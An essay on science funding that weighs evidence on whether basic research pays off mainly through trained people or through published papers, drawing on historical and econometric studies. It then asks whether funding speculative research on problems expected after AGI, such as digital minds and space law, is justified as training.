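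Careful use of the cutoff cannot remove this difficulty, because each extra grant brings more papers and more people at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that $10 million would lead to 1 patent if companies got only the papers, 0.5 if they got only the people, and 2.7 if they got both. Removing the people would then reduce the total by 1.7 patents, and removing the papers would reduce it by 2.2. These reductions add up to 3.9, more than the whole effect, so the total cannot be divided between papers and people. The share due to people could be 19 per cent (0.5 out of 2.7) if it means what they add on their own, or 63 per cent (1.7 out of 2.7) if it means what is lost without them. The NIH study provides only the combined figure of 2.7.

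The study's figures are therefore compatible with either view of whether trained people are the largest channel. The study's only evidence against the extreme claim, that companies use nothing but the skills of their new staff, is the large number of patents that cite the papers. A company that used only those skills would have had little reason to cite papers.

The economist Michael Andrews asked who was responsible for the patents near new American colleges. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, several places often competed to be the site of a college, and Andrews compared the winners with otherwise similar runners-up. Patenting rose where the colleges opened, but the colleges' own graduates and staff accounted for only a small part of the rise. Much of it seems to have come from other people who moved to the area.

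This finding counts against the view that universities benefit their surroundings mainly through the people they train. But it isn't evidence that papers provide the benefit either, since a growing town has more inventors whether or not any of them read journals. The study also covers only the area around the college. A graduate who moved to another state and invented something there would not have counted towards the local total, and the payroll records of recent American doctorates suggest that most do leave. So the study is weak evidence of what graduates are worth to the country as a whole.

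### The lag problem

How much papers seem to matter depends on how long one waits. Iaria and colleagues cite other research that found basic pharmaceutical research was associated with new drug approvals 17 to 24 years later, and that the general stock of basic science affected productivity after about 20 years. In 1923, the word "magnetron", for a device that generates microwaves, first appeared in a paper title in the journals they studied, and one of the first patents on cooking food with microwaves came in 1952. Even the German books that American publishers began reprinting in 1942 took time to be used, with first loans at Stanford peaking around 1955.

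Trained people produce benefits sooner than papers do. A new PhD can start work at a company within months, and her pay appears in the records the same year. A study that follows research for five or ten years will therefore count most of the early benefit from people and almost none of the benefit from papers that companies take up later. The next table shows how large this effect could be, using invented figures in which a graduate and a paper produce the same total benefit. The graduate produces benefits worth 10 a year for 40 years, while the paper produces nothing for 20 years and then 20 a year for the next 20.

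| Period counted | Benefit from the graduate | Benefit from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 100 | 0 |
| First 20 years | 200 | 0 |
| First 30 years | 300 | 200 |
| All 40 years | 400 | 400 |
| All 40 years, discounted at 3% a year | 231 | 165 |
| All 40 years, discounted at 5% a year | 172 | 94 |

Anyone who studied this case for ten years would wrongly conclude that the research had its effect only through people. Arora and colleagues allowed papers up to ten years to have an effect, so checks like theirs would not reveal the mistake.

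In the last two rows, the graduate and the paper have equal undiscounted totals, but at 3 per cent, the discount rate in the LHC calculation, the graduate is worth 40 per cent more. Part of the advantage that short studies give to people is therefore real, and part is an error caused by leaving out later years. A funder should correct for the missing years but still discount later benefits.

Trained people can also take a long time to have an effect. The émigré chemists' effect on American patents peaked about twenty years after 1933, so a ten-year study would have missed much of it. Other scientists, however, use papers quickly. When the First World War cut off the supply of journals, the output of scientists who had relied on them soon fell sharply. The long delay is mainly between science and products, so a study that measures only products will overstate how long papers take to have an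 effect.

Longer studies would reduce the bias but worsen the attribution problem. Azoulay and colleagues partly avoided this by following citations wherever they led, with no fixed delay, but that works only in fields where patents regularly cite papers, such as medicine.

### Mathematics, chemistry and medicine

The reprinted German books had very different effects in the two fields that Biasi and Moser studied.

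| | Mathematics, before 1942 | Mathematics, after | Chemistry, before 1942 | Chemistry, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language citations per book and year (after = 1956) | 0.20 | 1.89 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| American patents mentioning any of the books | 4 | 10 | 30 | 190 |

Citations to the mathematics books rose more than ninefold, while those to the chemistry books roughly doubled. Biasi and Moser attribute the difference to equipment, since a mathematician needs little more than pen and paper to build on a book, whereas a chemist needs a laboratory. Tacit knowledge would produce the same pattern, and citation counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Under either explanation, published results achieve more without their authors in theoretical subjects than in experimental ones.

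Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse after Nazi Germany dismissed their professors, although the books remained in the library. Books may be nearly enough for a trained mathematician, but students also need teachers.

How much published results achieve on their own depends on the kind of knowledge and on whether readers already have the other skills they need, not simply on the field. The chemistry books led to far more patents than the mathematics books did, and many of those patents cited Beilstein. Private companies seem to have bought most of the 600 or so sets that the American publisher sold. A handbook of compounds and their properties is about as codified as knowledge can be, and a company that already employs chemists can use it without meeting the people who compiled it. A new laboratory technique, like the one for building the TEA laser, is harder to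 use without such contact, even in the same field.

The claim that people are nearly the only channel therefore fails in the fields where it has been tested properly. Scientists in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine produced less when they lost access to new foreign research, and mathematicians who got cheap books produced more work that used them. Evidence from medical grants points the same way but less directly, because it is hard to separate the effect of a grant's published results from the effect of the people it trained.

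The claim that people are the largest channel through which research brings benefits is harder to dismiss. It is most plausible for large established companies, for experimental techniques too new to be in any handbook, and for benefits within the first ten years or so. It is least plausible for mathematics and other theoretical work, and for what scientists gain from each other's results. It may or may not hold for medicine. None of the wartime or NIH studies compares an extra paper with an extra trained person, so they can't rule out that people matter more overall, but given their findings, the burden of proof is on anyone who says so. People are certainly one channel, since even the German books were useful only to Americans who knew enough chemistry or mathematics, and enough German, to read them.

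## If trained people are the aim, is funding research the best way to get them?

Even if trained people are the largest benefit of basic research, they may be a poor reason to fund it. A government that wants more chemists can fund chemistry research, which trains some chemists along the way, or it can pay for scholarships, fellowships and courses. The better choice is whichever costs less per chemist of the same skill. Evidence that companies gain from PhD graduates does not show which choice is better, because companies would gain just as much from graduates who had learned the same things more cheaply.

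### The spin-off objection

The physicist Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the early 1960s, after US federal spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion to $14 billion a year in twelve years. He expected money to run short, and in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) he asked how a government should choose between scientific fields. He argued that a field's own experts can judge whether it is ready for progress and whether its people are competent, but that outsiders have to help judge whether it deserves large sums of public money, because that depends on its use to technology, neighbouring sciences and society.

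Research sometimes leads by accident to useful technology in a distant field, which people in Weinberg's day called fallout. Weinberg thought this was the exception, and he called waiting for it "rather overrated" as a way to solve a technological problem. Someone who wants a technology will usually do better to fund research on it.

He was thinking of devices, but the objection applies equally to trained people, and Weinberg counted the talent a field uses against it. He gave high-energy physics low marks for its bearing on other sciences, technology and human welfare, and wrote that these would not have bothered him if the field had needed few resources. He thought the main resource it used was brilliant people who could have contributed more elsewhere. He also thought that America was short of doctors partly because the government supported PhD students but not medical students, so bright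 people went into biological research instead. On this view, a field with few uses may train people well and still leave the country worse off.

In *Criteria for Scientific Choice II* (1964), Weinberg imagined having $200 million a year to slow population growth in India, which could be spent on fertility research or on distributing existing contraceptives. He argued that research with such a purpose should compete with other ways of achieving it, and that the money should come from the budget for that purpose, not from the science budget. By the same rule, research that a government funds to get trained people should compete with scholarships.

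The objection can be put as a formula. Let C be the cost of a research programme, R the value of its results, and D the lowest cost of training the same people equally well in some other way. However valuable those people are, the programme saves the funder only D by training them. It is therefore worth funding only if

R + D ≥ C.

(If the training is worth less than D, its actual value takes the place of D.)

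The Large Hadron Collider shows how much the cost of alternative training can matter. Florio and colleagues valued the collider's training at €5.5 billion, or about €150,000 per trainee, and its net gain at €2.9 billion. If trainees could have got the same advantage elsewhere for an extra €71,000 each, the training would be worth only €2.6 billion and the collider would just break even. If the alternative cost less than that, the collider would make a loss, even assuming that none of the wage premium came from the selection of abler people.

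Weinberg limited his argument to expensive research. He strongly favoured funding small-scale science with no outside purpose, as long as competent people did it, just as society supports artists and musicians. When C is small, R and D need not be large.

### Buying scientists directly

The economist Paul Romer made a more detailed case for spending on people in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001). He started from the identity that spending on researchers equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. If a government subsidises research but the number of researchers stays the same, companies bid against each other for the same people, and pay rises without any more research getting done.

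There is some evidence that increases in research funding go partly to higher pay for scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared government research spending with the pay of scientific staff. Between 1980 and 1984 a defence build-up raised federal research spending as a share of national income by 11 per cent. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. If spending on physicists also rose by 11 per cent, more than half of the increase went to higher pay. Romer described this as a short-run effect, and the higher pay might eventually attract more students.

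Romer doubted that funding more research would produce more scientists and engineers, because he thought American universities held students back. Among white students, 12 per cent of entrants planned to major in natural sciences and 9 per cent in engineering, but only 8 and 5 per cent of graduates took those degrees. A study of 21 selective universities found that 54 per cent of students in follow-on mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English. Romer suspected that universities with many staff in other departments had little reason to make science degrees easier to finish, which funding more laboratories would not change.

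He therefore proposed paying universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree, and creating a new kind of fellowship. The government would randomly pick some of the more than 100,000 American school pupils who passed an advanced calculus exam each year. It would promise each of them $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, at any institution, if they first earned a degree in science or engineering. Because the choice would be random, comparing the winners with the rest would show how many additional scientists the money had produced. About $1 billion a year would support 50,000 fellows at a time.

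The economist John Van Reenen later built on this argument, writing that human capital policies are attractive because they act directly on the number of potential innovators. He also pointed to an impressive body of research showing that tax credits and grants do get companies to do more research, so Romer's case against subsidising demand is weaker than the identity suggests.

Romer was mainly criticizing subsidies to companies, not grants to universities, but his description of graduate schools closely fits the claim about trained people. He wrote, as a criticism, that they produce people trained only for academic jobs "as a side effect of the production of basic research results".

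### Why training may not come separately

One reply is that nobody can learn to do research without doing some. A student can learn established methods in a classroom, but because the teacher already knows the answers, the student cannot practise choosing a problem she has a chance of solving, or deciding whether an odd result is a discovery or a mistake. If that is right, research and training are joint products, meaning that one process produces both, as raising sheep produces wool and mutton. The cost of training her some other way, D, then has to include the cost of some research.

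J. B. Adams, who worked on nuclear fusion in Britain, made a version of this argument in the 1960s, in an essay in the same anthology as Weinberg's papers. Adams held that basic research is part of scientific education, along with preserving knowledge and handing it on. He wrote that when scientists emigrate, their country can still read everything they publish, but it loses people to teach the next generation. The founders of CERN gave very few physicists permanent contracts because they wanted them to go back to their universities and teach.

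Adams also proposed that a government set its research budget by counting the active university scientists in each field, multiplying by the cost of keeping one of them working efficiently, and adding up the results. In high-energy physics that cost was about £30,000 a year per scientist. This rule would give the most money per head to the field with the most expensive equipment. It would also let scientists decide what was worth doing, a judgement Weinberg did not trust them to make alone.

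The joint-products argument is a good reason to fund research rather than classroom teaching, but a weak reason to fund any particular project. A student may have to do research to become a researcher, but she does not have to do it on a particular subject. If two projects would train her equally well, the funder should choose the one with better results or a lower cost. Training is a reason to prefer a project only if it trains people better than its rivals do, or teaches them something they cannot learn elsewhere.

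### What a good supervisor adds

If projects differ in how well they train people, a funder needs to know why. The best evidence is about the teachers. Good departments usually have successful students, but they also attract the best applicants, so their students might have succeeded anywhere. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) separates the effect of the department from that of selection by using the Nazi dismissals of 1933 and 1934, which removed 41 mathematicians, about 18 per cent of those with the right to teach at German universities. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematics staff, while some departments lost nobody.

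Waldinger had records of everyone who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and followed their careers into the 1980s. He scored professors by how often, over the next fifty years, other scientists cited the papers they had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, then averaged the scores in each department. Most departments that lost staff were large and better than average, and many lost their best people. The departments could not replace them quickly, partly because the state would not pay a new professor's salary along with the old one's pension.

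He then compared students before and after 1933 in departments that had lost different amounts of quality, using only the changes caused by the dismissals. A fall of one standard deviation in staff quality made students 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a leading journal and 10 points less likely ever to become full professors. Their work also received 6.3 fewer citations over their careers, when the average was about 11.

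This is strong evidence that the teacher matters, even among students who had already chosen an advanced degree in a demanding subject. But some of the loss may have come from interruption, since losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation is worse than having a mediocre one from the start. The figure for professorships is also hard to translate into a benefit for society, because chairs were limited and one that a student missed probably went to another. And all of Waldinger's outcomes are academic, so they do not show whether good supervisors also produce better industrial mathematicians.

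Waldinger measured professors' quality by their research output, so the result supports the view that training and research go together. Researchers who publish important work seem to have something to teach that weaker ones do not. The professors who stayed on did not suffer as their students did. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that they depended on good co-authors elsewhere. He suggested that young researchers need good people nearby because they do not yet have a network outside their university.

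None of this shows that the subject of the research matters. A funder that aims to train people should consider who will supervise the students at least as carefully as what they will study.

### Fellowships and grants

A funder can also choose whether to give money to the trainee or to the project. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied both, using every application for two kinds of NIH award between 1980 and 2000 to compare winners with people who had narrowly missed. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), they found that a postdoctoral fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 per cent. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), they found that a standard research grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, also led to about one more publication, an increase of only 7 per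 cent.

These percentages imply that the postdocs would have published about five papers without the award and the grant applicants would have published about fourteen. If a fellowship cost $150,000 in total (an invented figure), an additional paper would cost about eleven times as much through a grant as through a fellowship.

That ratio exaggerates the advantage of fellowships. Jacob and Lefgren suggested that researchers who are refused an NIH grant often find the money elsewhere, so their study may measure the effect of being refused by one agency rather than of having no money. The grant also pays for students and postdocs, and the count of their professor's papers leaves out whatever they go on to do, which is the main omission for a funder interested in training. A fellow's extra paper doesn't show greater skill either, since she may just have had more time to write.

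*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* covers people who applied for NIH fellowships between 1996 and 2008. Winning one raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of a standard research grant, which usually marks an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. But reviewers may favour applicants who have won before, so some of the increase may not come from better training. And because the NIH has a limited budget, a grant to a former fellow leaves less money for other applicants.

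Fellowships may also bring in people who would not otherwise have started graduate study. An NIH taskforce had recommended supporting fewer students as research assistants and more through fellowships and traineeships (places that a department awards from a training grant). Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, then studied American biomedical departments and found that when a department received more fellowships and traineeships, its total graduate enrolment rose, especially among women. Enrolment doesn't measure the quality of training, however. Judging that would require comparing how students on each kind of support do afterwards.

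How students are funded also affects who controls their training. A research assistant works on the project that her professor's grant pays for, while a student with her own fellowship can leave for a better supervisor. According to Romer, the share of federally supported doctoral students who were mainly research assistants rose from 55 to 63 per cent between 1980 and 1995, while the share on traineeships fell from 25 to 15 per cent. He reported that prominent scientists would defend this system in private, arguing that academic science depends on students who work as apprentices. If they are right, a professor has a reason to keep a student at the bench even when the student would learn more by doing something else.

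Grants and fellowships overlap, however, because a fellow still needs a laboratory, which a grant usually pays for. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, which uses data on nearly everyone who has earned a PhD in science or engineering in the United States since 1950, identifies the federal government as by far the largest source of support for their training, in money and in kind. A government that cuts its research budget because it doubts the value of the results will therefore also train fewer people. The size of the drop depends on which agency it cuts. *Federal Funding of Doctoral Recipients* reports that the NSF supports more graduate students per dollar than other federal agencies, although this may be partly because it funds a good deal of mathematics and computer science, which need little equipment.

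All these studies support the claim that trained people are one channel, but they do not compare people with papers, so they cannot show which channel is larger.

### Too many PhDs?

Training is a waste if nobody needs more people with it, even if it is cheap and excellent. Critics say this is happening in American biomedical science, where universities take on doctoral students to staff laboratories rather than because the students have careers ahead of them. Jiang and colleagues list the biologist Bruce Alberts and the economist Paula Stephan among the critics, and cite work by Shulamit Kahn and Donna Ginther that found that the return on a postdoc in later earnings is quite low.

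New PhDs were already taking longer to find permanent jobs in science by the 1990s. Romer cited a 1998 US National Research Council report on the life sciences, which found that the share of people still in postdoctoral posts three or four years after their doctorates rose from 6 per cent in 1973 to 29 per cent in 1995. The share without a permanent full-time job in science or engineering after five or six years rose from 11 to 39 per cent over the same period. Across the natural sciences and engineering, the number of recent PhDs working in universities grew by 6,000 between the early 1980s and 1995, while the number with faculty posts stayed at about 8,500.

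The other side sees long postdocs as extra training, which science needs as it becomes more complex. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that if this were true, pay should rise quickly once the training began to take effect. They found instead that in fields where the share of graduates becoming postdocs was 10 percentage points higher, average pay in the third year was $3,660 lower, and pay growth over three years was 7.7 percentage points lower. Three years may be too short a test, because many postdocs would still have been in training, but the figures don't support the optimists' view.

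Fields differ too much for a single answer to be useful for all of science. The table shows first jobs after the doctorate. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other shares.

| Field | University faculty | Postdoc | Industry, government or non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 9% | 58% | 33% |
| Chemistry | 2.5% | about 45% | 52% |
| Physics | about 16% | 38% | 46% |
| Engineering | about 10% | 22.5% | 67% |
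| Social sciences | 35% | 41% | 23% |

Ginther described each field as a separate labour market, with engineers serving shorter postdocs for much higher pay than biomedical scientists.

Romer replied to the critics that universities were training too many people for the wrong jobs. He thought a glut of aspiring professors could exist alongside a shortage of researchers in companies. He proposed raising the share of PhDs who could work in industry, for example through new programmes in bioinformatics, while leaving traditional doctorates unchanged. This is persuasive for engineering and computing, where companies were hiring, but it depends on students being willing to leave academic science. Romer cited evidence from Scott Stern that people with doctorates accept substantially lower wages to stay in it.

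That preference also weakens the critics' case, because it may explain part of the low pay, but the problem remains. If a field lacks enough equipment, posts or good questions for all its researchers, an additional researcher adds less than the average one, whatever pay she would accept.

Paying directly for more scientists would lower their pay. The journalist Colin Macilwain argued in *Nature* that when governments promote science careers in schools, they inflate supply and let employers cut salaries. Hill's blog post *Leave science careers to the market?* discusses this argument. Romer's policy works partly in the same way, because spreading the same money over more scientists means lower pay for each. Companies and their customers may gain while scientists lose, and if able students notice, fewer of them will choose science. The spin-off objection implies that a funder should buy training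 wherever it is cheapest, but the low cost of a postdoc may be a sign that the country already has enough postdocs.

### When a research project trains people well

The case for funding a project as training is strongest when the project has good supervisors, its students find out when they are wrong, its methods are useful elsewhere, and employers want people who know those methods. Of these conditions, good supervision has the best evidence, which comes from Waldinger's study.

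The case for feedback rests more on argument than measurement. The British physicists who copied the TEA laser learned quickly when they had misunderstood something, because the laser didn't work. In other fields, a student's only judges are people who share her assumptions. Weinberg warned that referees in a narrow speciality check whether a paper follows the community's rules but not whether the rules make sense. He quoted von Neumann, who thought that mathematics far from its empirical sources risked becoming a mass of detail, unless it had neighbouring subjects in closer contact with the world or was guided by people of exceptional taste. A student in such a field may become very good at satisfying referees without learning to tell a sound argument from a fashionable one. A funder can ask for outside checks, such as predictions with dates on them, problems with known answers mixed in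 with the open ones, or reviewers from a neighbouring field, which Weinberg recommended for grant panels.

Widely useful methods matter because few students will spend their careers on their dissertation topic. Companies that hired stem-cell scientists seemed to choose those who knew a wide range of techniques, and most physicists who move into finance presumably never use their dissertation research again. An application for training money could list the skills each student will gain, and the funder could cross out those needed only for that project. If few remain, the project has a weak case for training money, though it may still deserve funding for its results.

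The easiest condition to check is whether employers want the skill, but universities have often not helped students check it. Romer had an assistant begin applications to the top ten American graduate departments in each of six scientific subjects and ask what their graduates earned. None of the 60 sent salary figures, even after a second request, while seven of the ten leading business schools included them in the application packet. Linked payroll records now make such figures much easier to produce. A funder that pays for research in order to train people could require them from every department it supports, including the pay and occupation of students who left the field. It could then stop funding training in departments where most of those who leave end up in jobs they could have had without it.

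## Does the finding carry over to research on problems expected after AGI?

The case for funding research on post-AGI problems as training rests on an inference from chemistry, physics and medicine, which differ from it in important ways. A funder can ask a chemistry department what its former students earn, but nobody has such figures for people who study the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of asteroids, because hardly anyone has trained in these subjects and most decisions about them have yet to come up. Most of the argument comes from two essays and a paper.

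### Why early work on distant problems loses value

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) discusses when to work on risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord imagined somebody who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She would have achieved more by waiting until she could see the problem clearly. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

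Ord thought other kinds of work were worth more if done early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens, because fewer people then spend years going the wrong way. Education and other self-improvement can be used for more years when they come early. Work on growth can multiply effort, since an hour spent recruiting might yield a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to go through stages in order, and adding people at the end can't shorten them. He was least sure about the last reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

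He also guessed that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value as usual. On the same baseline, his two guesses together imply that an hour of such work is worth over a hundred times as much as an hour of specific research, but he had no data for either guess.

Ord's reasoning favours training people in skills that suit many problems, rather than funding speculative research as training in general. He said that flexible resources, such as money or political influence, suffer least from nearsightedness because people can use them for whatever proves important. If asteroid claims turn out not to matter, expertise only in the law of asteroid claims will lose nearly as much of its value as a paper on the subject. He did accept some early specific research for its side effects, such as finding out whether a risk is credible, winning academic respect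 for the subject and giving a movement a focus.

Ord assumed most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. He recommended mostly general work for the next decade and more specific research after that. The decade ended in 2024, so on his schedule funders should already be moving towards specific research, and the shorter timelines many people now expect would have called for an earlier shift.

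### Which problems can wait for better AI?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Some people who agree with them would leave every problem except AI safety to later AI. They argue that other preparations are wasted if AI escapes human control, and that otherwise AI can solve the remaining problems itself.

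The two philosophers partly accept this. They say that searching for new drugs by hand today makes a difference until AI can do the searching, but little after that. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because they expect both to come late in the explosion.

They give several reasons not to defer everything. Some problems will arrive before AI can help, such as an attempt by a small group to seize a country with AI's assistance. Some decisions set precedents for later ones. Some things, such as training people, take years however clever the available AI is. If people remain in charge, they will decide partly from what they already know, and they may not be able to learn fast enough once the intelligence explosion has begun.

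This is close to the claim about trained people, but it concerns the people who will make the decisions. A senior official who needs to understand AI could take a course. Paying a doctoral student to write about digital minds is an indirect way to teach officials, and it works only if the student later advises them or becomes an official.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do want at least some people to develop expertise even in nanotechnology and other problems expected later. They reason that these technologies might affect problems that come sooner, and that experts could work out earlier how much a subject matters and what, if anything, to do about it now. Most of this benefit would come as advice over the next few years, so it is closer to a research result than to a reserve of talent. It would also take only a few people per problem, a much smaller programme than "training experts" suggests.

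### The field-building argument

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, directly compared this kind of research with basic research. In *AI Governance* (2020), he contrasted two ways of valuing a research grant. Under the "product model", the funder is buying written answers to particular questions, as with research on a vaccine. Under the "field building model", the funder is mostly buying expertise from several disciplines, more competent researchers, public authority for thoughtful people, a larger network that can take in newcomers, and a way of screening, training and placing junior researchers. He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written answers.

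Dafoe presented no data for his estimate of 80 per cent. The figure covers five kinds of benefit, some of which are not training, so it does not measure training's share alone. Screening, for example, identifies able people but does not make them more able. If the estimate is right, trained people might be the largest channel in AI governance or one of several of similar size.

Dafoe added that governments typically justify basic research by its by-products, such as national expertise and absorptive capacity. This is true of one tradition in science policy, though not of Arrow and Nelson's. He also thought aiming for good research might still be the best way to get these by-products, just as agencies award grants on the merits of the proposal.

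### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument for funding speculative research mainly as training has five premises.

1. Basic research benefits society largely through the people it trains.
2. Speculative research trains people about as well as laboratory science does.
3. Somebody will employ those people where their skill is useful.
4. They will be able to influence decisions when the problem arrives.
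5. The written results will not keep, because the problem will arrive in another form or because later researchers, human or AI, will do the work better.

The evidence firmly supports only a weak version of premise 1, that trained people are one channel through which basic research brings benefits. The main evidence that they are the largest channel leaves out the social sciences and humanities, which include much of the work on digital minds and space law.

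If premise 5 is true, premise 1 hardly matters. Results that don't last are worth nothing, so training is the only one of the two benefits left, whatever happens in chemistry. But this makes the conclusion harder to support, because the research must then be the cheapest way to train the same people.

Funding research might be the cheapest way to train people in a subject with no textbooks. Nobody can take an established course on how to represent copyable minds in a parliament, so the only way to learn the subject may be to work on it. Dafoe held that any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, but that he had learned a great deal by working on the problem, much of it hard to put into writing. This is a fair description of tacit knowledge, although it is one researcher's account of his own learning.

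### Learning without finding out that you were wrong

Unlike the physicists who copied the TEA laser, someone who proposes rules for property in space may not find out for decades, if ever, whether they would have worked. This weak feedback is the main reason to doubt premise 2, since a student can grow more confident for years without getting any better.

Students can learn without a laboratory, as the German mathematics students in Waldinger's study did. But mathematicians can check their proofs, and speculative work only occasionally offers a similar test. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider giving every instance of an AI system one vote, and point out that most of the political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. A student who had proposed the rule could see from this that it was a bad one before any digital minds existed. Careful argument can expose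 contradictions and perverse incentives, but it is much worse at showing which of two sensible proposals would work.

The amount of feedback depends on the project. A student who tests whether language models can report accurately on their own internal states gets data that may show she is wrong, and learns experimental methods that a company might want. A student who drafts a clause for a space treaty can study what happened to earlier treaties. A student who speculates about societies a thousand years after AGI has no such evidence to test her ideas against. All three projects are called "post-AGI" research, and premise 2 is plausible for the first two.

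These fields are also very small. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which invited applications in 2026 for work on digital minds, described the small number of people working on the subject as the main bottleneck. One more person may matter a great deal in a small field, but small fields have few of the experienced supervisors on whom good training depends. Longview seems aware of this, because it offered to support organisations that supervise independent technical researchers. The same few people also review each other's work, so a shared mistake can go uncorrected for a long time.

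A small field may gain more from established researchers than from students. An experienced neuroscientist or lawyer who takes up digital minds would already know how to do research, and might draw others in, as the émigré chemists did in America. Longview's research fellowships are for such people. Applicants need a finished or nearly finished doctorate in computer science, neuroscience, a related technical subject, law, medicine or applied social science, although equivalent experience will do in exceptional cases.

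Such a fellowship mostly redirects people trained elsewhere. Its added value is how much more useful their work on digital minds is than what they would otherwise have done, which might have been useful too. Longview asks applicants what they would do without the fellowship. Their answers provide a comparison that most studies of trained people lack, but applicants who want the money have some reason to make the alternative sound worse.

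### Who will employ the experts?

The evidence that companies benefit more from graduates than from papers depends on companies being able to employ the graduates. A physicist whose dissertation leads nowhere can join a chip-maker or a bank, but no company is looking to hire an expert on the ownership of other star systems. Premise 3 therefore lacks this support.

Some employers hire people to work on the nearer problems. Longview reported in 2026 that large AI companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had hired people over the previous year to work on digital minds. It also named new research organisations, such as Eleos AI and a centre at New York University. These employers can take on a small number of specialists, but not a large cohort of graduates.

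The rest of the demand comes largely from donors. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy and two other funders set up a consortium to support research on digital sentience, including career transition fellowships (*Digital sentience funding opportunities*). Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* later listed about $2.5 million in projects from that round that it had vetted but nobody had funded. At the salaries Longview offers its research fellows, $55,000 to $150,000 a year, that would pay for 17 to 45 years of one researcher's time. When the same donors pay for both the training and the jobs, a change in their priorities can end both at once. A chip-maker's demand for physicists is steadier because their work earns the company money.

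Governments would be the natural employers for people who understand treaties and rights. *Position* (2024) argues that AI governance has gaps in technical tools and talent, and that regulation may fail or do harm as a result. But the paper describes a shortage of people to regulate today's AI systems, which is little evidence of demand for people who have spent five years studying the claims of digital minds.

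A shortage can also occur when enough people have the skill. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that governments often reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications, and that agencies could attract more experts by raising pay. If they are right, training more people would produce more applicants but fill few posts. Romer complained that American policy subsidised demand for scientists while neglecting supply, but in this case policy may be neglecting demand.

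The benefits would also come through public decisions rather than products. A better treaty on asteroid mining might be worth a great deal to the world, but the lawyer who drafted it would earn an ordinary salary. Nearly all the value of her training would go to other people, so the case for public or charitable funding is stronger than it is for training an industrial chemist. For the same reason, a funder could support such training for twenty years and have no figure like graduate earnings to show whether it had worked.

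### Will anyone ask them?

Dafoe concluded that a government needs experts who can adapt what they know and whom powerful people trust, because experts can help only if the people in power listen. Dafoe's example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but nobody then could have written a usable plan for controlling them, because so much depended on Truman, Stalin, the new United Nations and the technical details of making a bomb.

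In his account, the most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. The effort failed, which shows that expertise can be necessary without being enough. The case is also weak support for the idea that speculative research is useful as training, because Bush and Oppenheimer owed their knowledge and standing mainly to wartime science.

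An intelligence explosion might make expertise both more valuable and harder to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times as fast. Officials with so little time can't commission a study or advertise for a specialist, so they will rely on people they already know. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that officials choose advisers largely on acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. A funder who accepts premise 4 should therefore care where its trainees work as well as what they know, and a placement in a ministry might be more useful than an extra year of research.

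Trainees also have to be available when the problem arrives. If one in ten left the subject each year (an invented figure), 35 per cent would remain after ten years and 7 per cent after 25. Those who left would take general skills elsewhere, but the funder could no longer count on them as a reserve. Ord counted something as self-improvement only if it lasted with little upkeep, and expert knowledge of a fast-moving subject may need a lot of upkeep.

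### Some results do keep

Premise 5 holds for detailed plans, but less well for statements of a problem. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalled attending seminars in 2012 and 2013 for *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. He found them frustrating and thought the work too speculative to have much effect. He now says he was wrong, and that the book was so influential that most people who use its ideas do not know where they came from.

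Most of those people never met Bostrom, so codified knowledge had the effect Arrow and Nelson expected. But this is a single success, and the speculative books that had no influence are forgotten. Influence also does not show that the ideas were right. The story is good evidence, though, that a professional philosopher in the room could not tell which speculative work would matter.

Wells is a similar case. Dafoe says Wells's sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control of atomic weapons. Wells had trained nobody and had no part in the negotiations thirty years later. His book described the problem well enough for a stranger to act on it, though it did not contain a workable plan.

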